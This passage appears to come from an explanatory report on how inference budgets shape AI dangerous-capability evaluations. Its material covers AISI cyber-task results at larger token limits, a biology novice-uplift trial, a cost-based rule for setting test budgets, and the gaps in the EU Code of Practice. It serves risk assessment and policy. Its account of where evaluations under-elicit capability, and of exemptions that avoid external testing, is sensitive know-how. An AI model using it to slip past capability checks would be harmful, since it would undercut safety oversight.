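The measured productivity gain from AI shrinks as the measure gets closer to finished work. METR cites Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as many lines of code with Claude Mythos Preview. The staff estimated that their own productivity rose about fourfold, and people in a METR survey estimated a gain of about twofold. When METR timed developers at work, it found that AI made them only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast.

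These figures come from different people using different models. METR believes the last one is too low, partly because developers who expected a lot from AI were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures the gain. Still, every productivity estimate is far below the eightfold rise in code.

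Another warning sign comes from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, though one would expect better-paid jobs to take longer and be harder for a model. A main contributor to METR's time-horizon paper says he still can't explain the result.

Forecasts for other occupations are even less certain. METR found that time horizons for using a computer by sight, as office workers do, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. If both double every four months, computer use is about two years behind software tasks (calculated). A result in programming or mathematics, at any budget, should therefore change a forecast about office work much less than one about programming.

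Benchmark scores have so far tracked what customers spend on AI fairly well, so it would go too far to say that they predict nothing about the economy. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of benchmark performance, although the group expects revenue growth to slow. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release.

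## What should it change in a risk assessment?

A success that costs $5,000 a task is of little use to a company answering customer complaints, but it can matter a great deal to someone judging whether AI could help people do serious harm. A harmful task may need to succeed only once, and some of the people who might try it can pay. Risk assessors therefore want to know the best performance anyone could get out of a model. Evaluators' efforts to draw out that performance, for example with better prompts, more tools or a larger budget, are called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends testing models at the upper limit of their abilities.

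A low average success rate can understate the risk, because an attacker can try many times. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 5% of attempts, and each attempt costs $10. Someone who makes 45 attempts has a 90% chance of at least one success, for $450. This assumes that they can recognise a success and that the failures don't get them caught. A person breaking into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, but a failed laboratory experiment can waste weeks.

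An assessor can also use the budget to judge who might pose a risk. McFadyen and colleagues point out that high-budget performance shows what well-resourced groups could achieve, while low-budget performance shows what is open to everyone else. As prices fall, more people can afford what once only well-resourced groups could buy.

### Testing today what people can afford next year

In a May 2025 talk, Ben Cottier argued that because prices drop so quickly, today's expensive tests preview what many people will soon be able to afford. He estimated that finding out what the best models can do might cost millions of dollars a year. Without such tests, he warned, people may not see a large and widespread impact coming until the capability behind it is already cheap.

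A little algebra turns this into a rule for setting a test budget. If prices fall r-fold a year, a task that costs C today will cost C / r^h in h years. Someone with a budget of B will then be able to afford it if C is no more than B × r^h. To anticipate what that person could do in h years, an evaluator should therefore test now with a budget of

B × r^h

For a budget of $1,000, one year and the 13-fold average decline, that is $13,000. Here B covers everything the person can spend on the task, including failed attempts. The test budget grows quickly with a faster decline or a longer outlook:

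| Yearly fall in price | Six months ahead | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $2,200 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| 13-fold | $3,600 | $13,000 | $169,000 |
| 75-fold | $8,700 | $75,000 | $5.6 million |

The evaluator should choose h to match the time it takes to prepare safeguards. At $13,000 a task, testing a model on 100 tasks costs $1.3 million, which fits Cottier's estimate if an evaluator tests a few models a year.

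The same formula shows how much warning a completed test gives. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, a $13,000 test gives one year's warning about people with $1,000 to spend and nearly two years' about people with $100. It gives no warning about a criminal group with $100,000, which can already spend more than the evaluator did.

### What happened when AISI raised its limits

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens or steps an agent can use. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reported results from raising those caps on their private cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the field typically uses. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

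Even with the 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Almost anyone can pay that, so an evaluation with a much lower limit underestimates what people can already do at current prices. The $13,000 test budget from the rule would pay for more than 200 of AISI's most expensive runs.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate AISI measured. AISI's illustrative example is a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens, which might reach 30% at 50 million. On that curve, a 13-fold larger budget adds about 20 points (calculated).

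Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts. As the budget grows, this cost first falls because more runs succeed, then rises once the extra money mostly prolongs runs that will fail anyway. The budget at which it is lowest is a good guide to what an economical attacker would spend. But an evaluator who stops there could miss successes on the hardest tasks, and a rich attacker with one particular target won't mind an inefficient search.

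In a follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, from thousands for a task that takes a person a minute to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, a simulated attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

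AISI runs each cyber task five times, which is enough to show a trend but not to rule out a rare success. If all five runs fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%. McFadyen and colleagues require at least two successful runs, which excludes lucky results. But a task that the model solves one time in five, often enough for a persistent attacker, would meet that requirement only 26% of the time (calculated).

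McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models are more reliable, and this extends to cyber tasks, especially the harder ones. Both determined and careless attackers therefore need fewer attempts with each generation of models.

The tests have flaws that can understate or overstate a model's capability. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI noted that the model was still improving at 100 million tokens, so the score was probably too low. But the simulated networks were easier targets than real ones. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network.

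### How well does the rule hold up?

AISI's figures allow a rough check. Raising the token budget 20-fold lengthened the horizon from 2 hours to 14. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the smaller budget should be enough for the same performance after about 14 months. AISI had separately estimated that horizons at the 2.5-million-token limit were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, they would grow from 2 hours to 14 in about 13 months (calculated).

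The two answers are close partly by luck. The 13-fold rate comes from other kinds of task, AISI's trend may not continue, and the comparison is based on a constant token price.

The rule can also recommend spending too much, because performance sometimes levels off. McFadyen and colleagues raised budgets well beyond those that published evaluations typically use:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
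|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a budget 600 times as large barely improved results. An evaluator who sees results level off like this can stop early. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as the budget grows. However, results can also level off because the test has a time limit or because the scaffold handles long runs badly, and an attacker might use a better scaffold.

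METR (2026) distinguishes between a model's score at high spending and the spending it needs to reach a fixed score. The score at high spending has no clear value if performance never levels off, and the cost of a fixed score can't be determined if the model never reaches it. For a risk assessment, the cost of a fixed score is usually more useful, because an assessor can compare the price of a dangerous ability with what different people can afford. A lower bound, such as "more than $13,000", is still informative.

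A more serious weakness is that next year's model may do things that today's models can't do at any budget. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, stopped improving well before its budget ran out, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. Seven months later, a version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. No amount of spending on Sonnet 4.5 would have revealed this. The rule therefore gives a minimum for what people will be able to do, and evaluators have to repeat the expensive tests for each new model. Low-budget tests can also understate how fast the best models are improving. Over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

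The rate r is uncertain too. Researchers have measured it mainly on mathematics, science questions, software and games, and it may differ for harmful tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer tokens on cyber tasks that models could already solve, but found no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

The right rate also depends on which models a person can use. If the safeguards on commercial models work, someone planning harm has to rely on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Prices for open models have fallen at least 4.5-fold a year, and at that rate the test budget would be $4,500 instead of $13,000. But Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less on several benchmarks.

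### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The cyber tests involve an AI system working alone on a computer. Some dangerous projects also need people with practical skills, and for those projects a model's score may be a poor guide to the risk.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus.

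Four people with AI help completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also got further through almost all the intermediate steps. The team later pooled the results and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

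Only nine people finished, so the trial couldn't reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They caution against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

The trial also did not involve high-budget use. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than AISI has allowed for a single cyber task. But a bigger budget might not have helped much. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models often made mistakes in specialised parts of the work, and novices may not have known enough to spot them.

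The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores overstated what mid-2025 models could do for an average novice, but much weaker evidence about skilled people or newer models. It also shows where the test-budget rule applies, because falling AI prices reduce only the AI part of a project's cost. If AI accounts for $5,000 of a $100,000 project, a 13-fold fall in its price reduces the total cost by less than 5%. For a project like that, assessors learn more by testing people working with the model than by giving the model more tokens.

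### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most detailed rules on test budgets. Companies can voluntarily follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by the experts who led the drafting. The statement accompanies the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Companies that sign the Code agree to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", for example by adjusting test-time compute. They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They also agree to give their evaluators "adequate compute budgets", including for long, parallel and repeated runs.

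The requirement to match misuse actors gives the evaluator a way to choose B but doesn't set a figure. If costs fall 13-fold over a one-year outlook, planning for a hobbyist with $100 means testing at $1,300 a task, while planning for a group with $100,000 means testing at $1.3 million. Two companies could therefore both claim to follow the Code even if one's budget were a thousand times the other's.

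Under the Code, companies should estimate when their models will reach a higher level of risk and review their safety frameworks against expected use over the next 12 months. It has no explicit provision for testing for what those people will be able to afford later, but a company that took the other two provisions seriously would set h to at least one year.

One exemption could allow a dangerous model to skip external evaluation. A company can use it if its new model is similar in safety to one already assessed, and part of the evidence is that the new model scores no higher on some quick benchmarks. Newer models tend to gain more from extra compute, so two models that score the same on a small budget can differ widely on a large one. The exemption also requires that no known difference would increase the risk, but a company won't know of a difference it hasn't tested for.

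Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have their own safety frameworks, which tie stronger safeguards to specified dangerous abilities. Tests determine whether a model has one of these abilities, so the outcome can depend on the testing budget. A rise from 5% to 30%, as in AISI's illustration, could take a model across a threshold. METR (2025) outlines what such a framework should contain, including state-of-the-art elicitation and a safety margin.

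The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirements with what eight developers reported. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included flexible token limits for cyber tasks and pass@5 scores for some weapons-related tests. Five attempts are more likely than one to reveal a capability, but if a model succeeds at a task only 1% of the time, all five will fail about 95% of the time.

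### Laws that count only training compute

The law must first determine which models need these tests. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that heavy spending on inference can lift a smaller model to the level of one above the threshold. (Forethought published an earlier version in February 2025 as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*.) He cites an estimate that multiplying inference compute by ten improves performance as much as multiplying training compute by three to ten. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute. Even at the low end of the estimate, it would match a model trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ operations,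 well above the EU's threshold (calculated).

Ord acknowledges that performance often levels off before reaching such a large increase, though developers are finding ways to delay this. Few people could afford to spend so much on every task, but someone might do it for a handful of important ones.

The high cost of running a model reduces some risks much more than others. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. Stealing the model is also less profitable, because the thief still has to pay to run it. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than people, which would give policymakers and safety researchers time to study them before they spread. But Ord notes that none of this helps much against someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as a person seeking information about chemical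 or biological weapons. A high-budget result is therefore more worrying for harms that need only one success than for harms such as mass fraud, which need many cheap attempts.

The drafters of the EU Code worry that the training threshold will catch too many models. They had expected the rules to cover about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. Ord wants to keep such thresholds because the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training. He suggests that regulators could also rely on tests of ability that assume a large inference budget, which the AI Act allows but California's law does not.

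Some high-budget results may never become public. A company can use expensive runs to generate training data for its next model, and Ord points out that the EU's threshold requires oversight only once a model is on the European market. Outsiders might not learn of a new ability until it was already cheap to use. He therefore recommends that companies disclose what their current systems can do, including unreleased ones.

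### False alarms and late warnings

Testing with large budgets will sometimes raise a false alarm. A company might delay a useful model or block legitimate research because of an ability that stays expensive or never works outside the test. The EU Code covers this problem, with the example of reducing biological risks without unduly limiting beneficial medical uses.

Suppose the unnecessary safeguards would cost F, a late warning would cost L, and the chance that the danger is real is p. Acting early is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means that p must be greater than

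F / (F + L)

If the safeguards would cost $10 million and a late warning $1 billion, the safeguards are worth adding when the chance of real danger is above about 1%. If a late warning would cost only $50 million, the chance has to be above 17%. For the worst harms, however, the cost of a late warning is largely guesswork, and a high enough guess can justify almost any restriction.

Evaluators can avoid some of this problem by matching the response to what the task costs. If a model can do a dangerous task for $1,000, and the concern is people who can spend that much, the company needs safeguards before release. If the model succeeds only at $13,000, the company probably has about a year to prepare and may not need to delay the release. Preparing costs much less than withholding a model, so a false alarm does less damage. The company should still test every new model, because it loses that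 year if the next one can do the task for $500.

Evaluators can also test in stages, starting with a small budget and raising it only for tasks the model hasn't solved, until larger budgets produce no new successes.

Assessments of open models need to look further ahead, because a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts but can't recall one that people have already downloaded. If costs fall 13-fold a year, testing what someone with $1,000 could do in three years would mean spending $2.2 million a task today. Evaluators are unlikely to spend that much, so they would have to extrapolate from smaller runs, and AISI is still developing methods for doing so.
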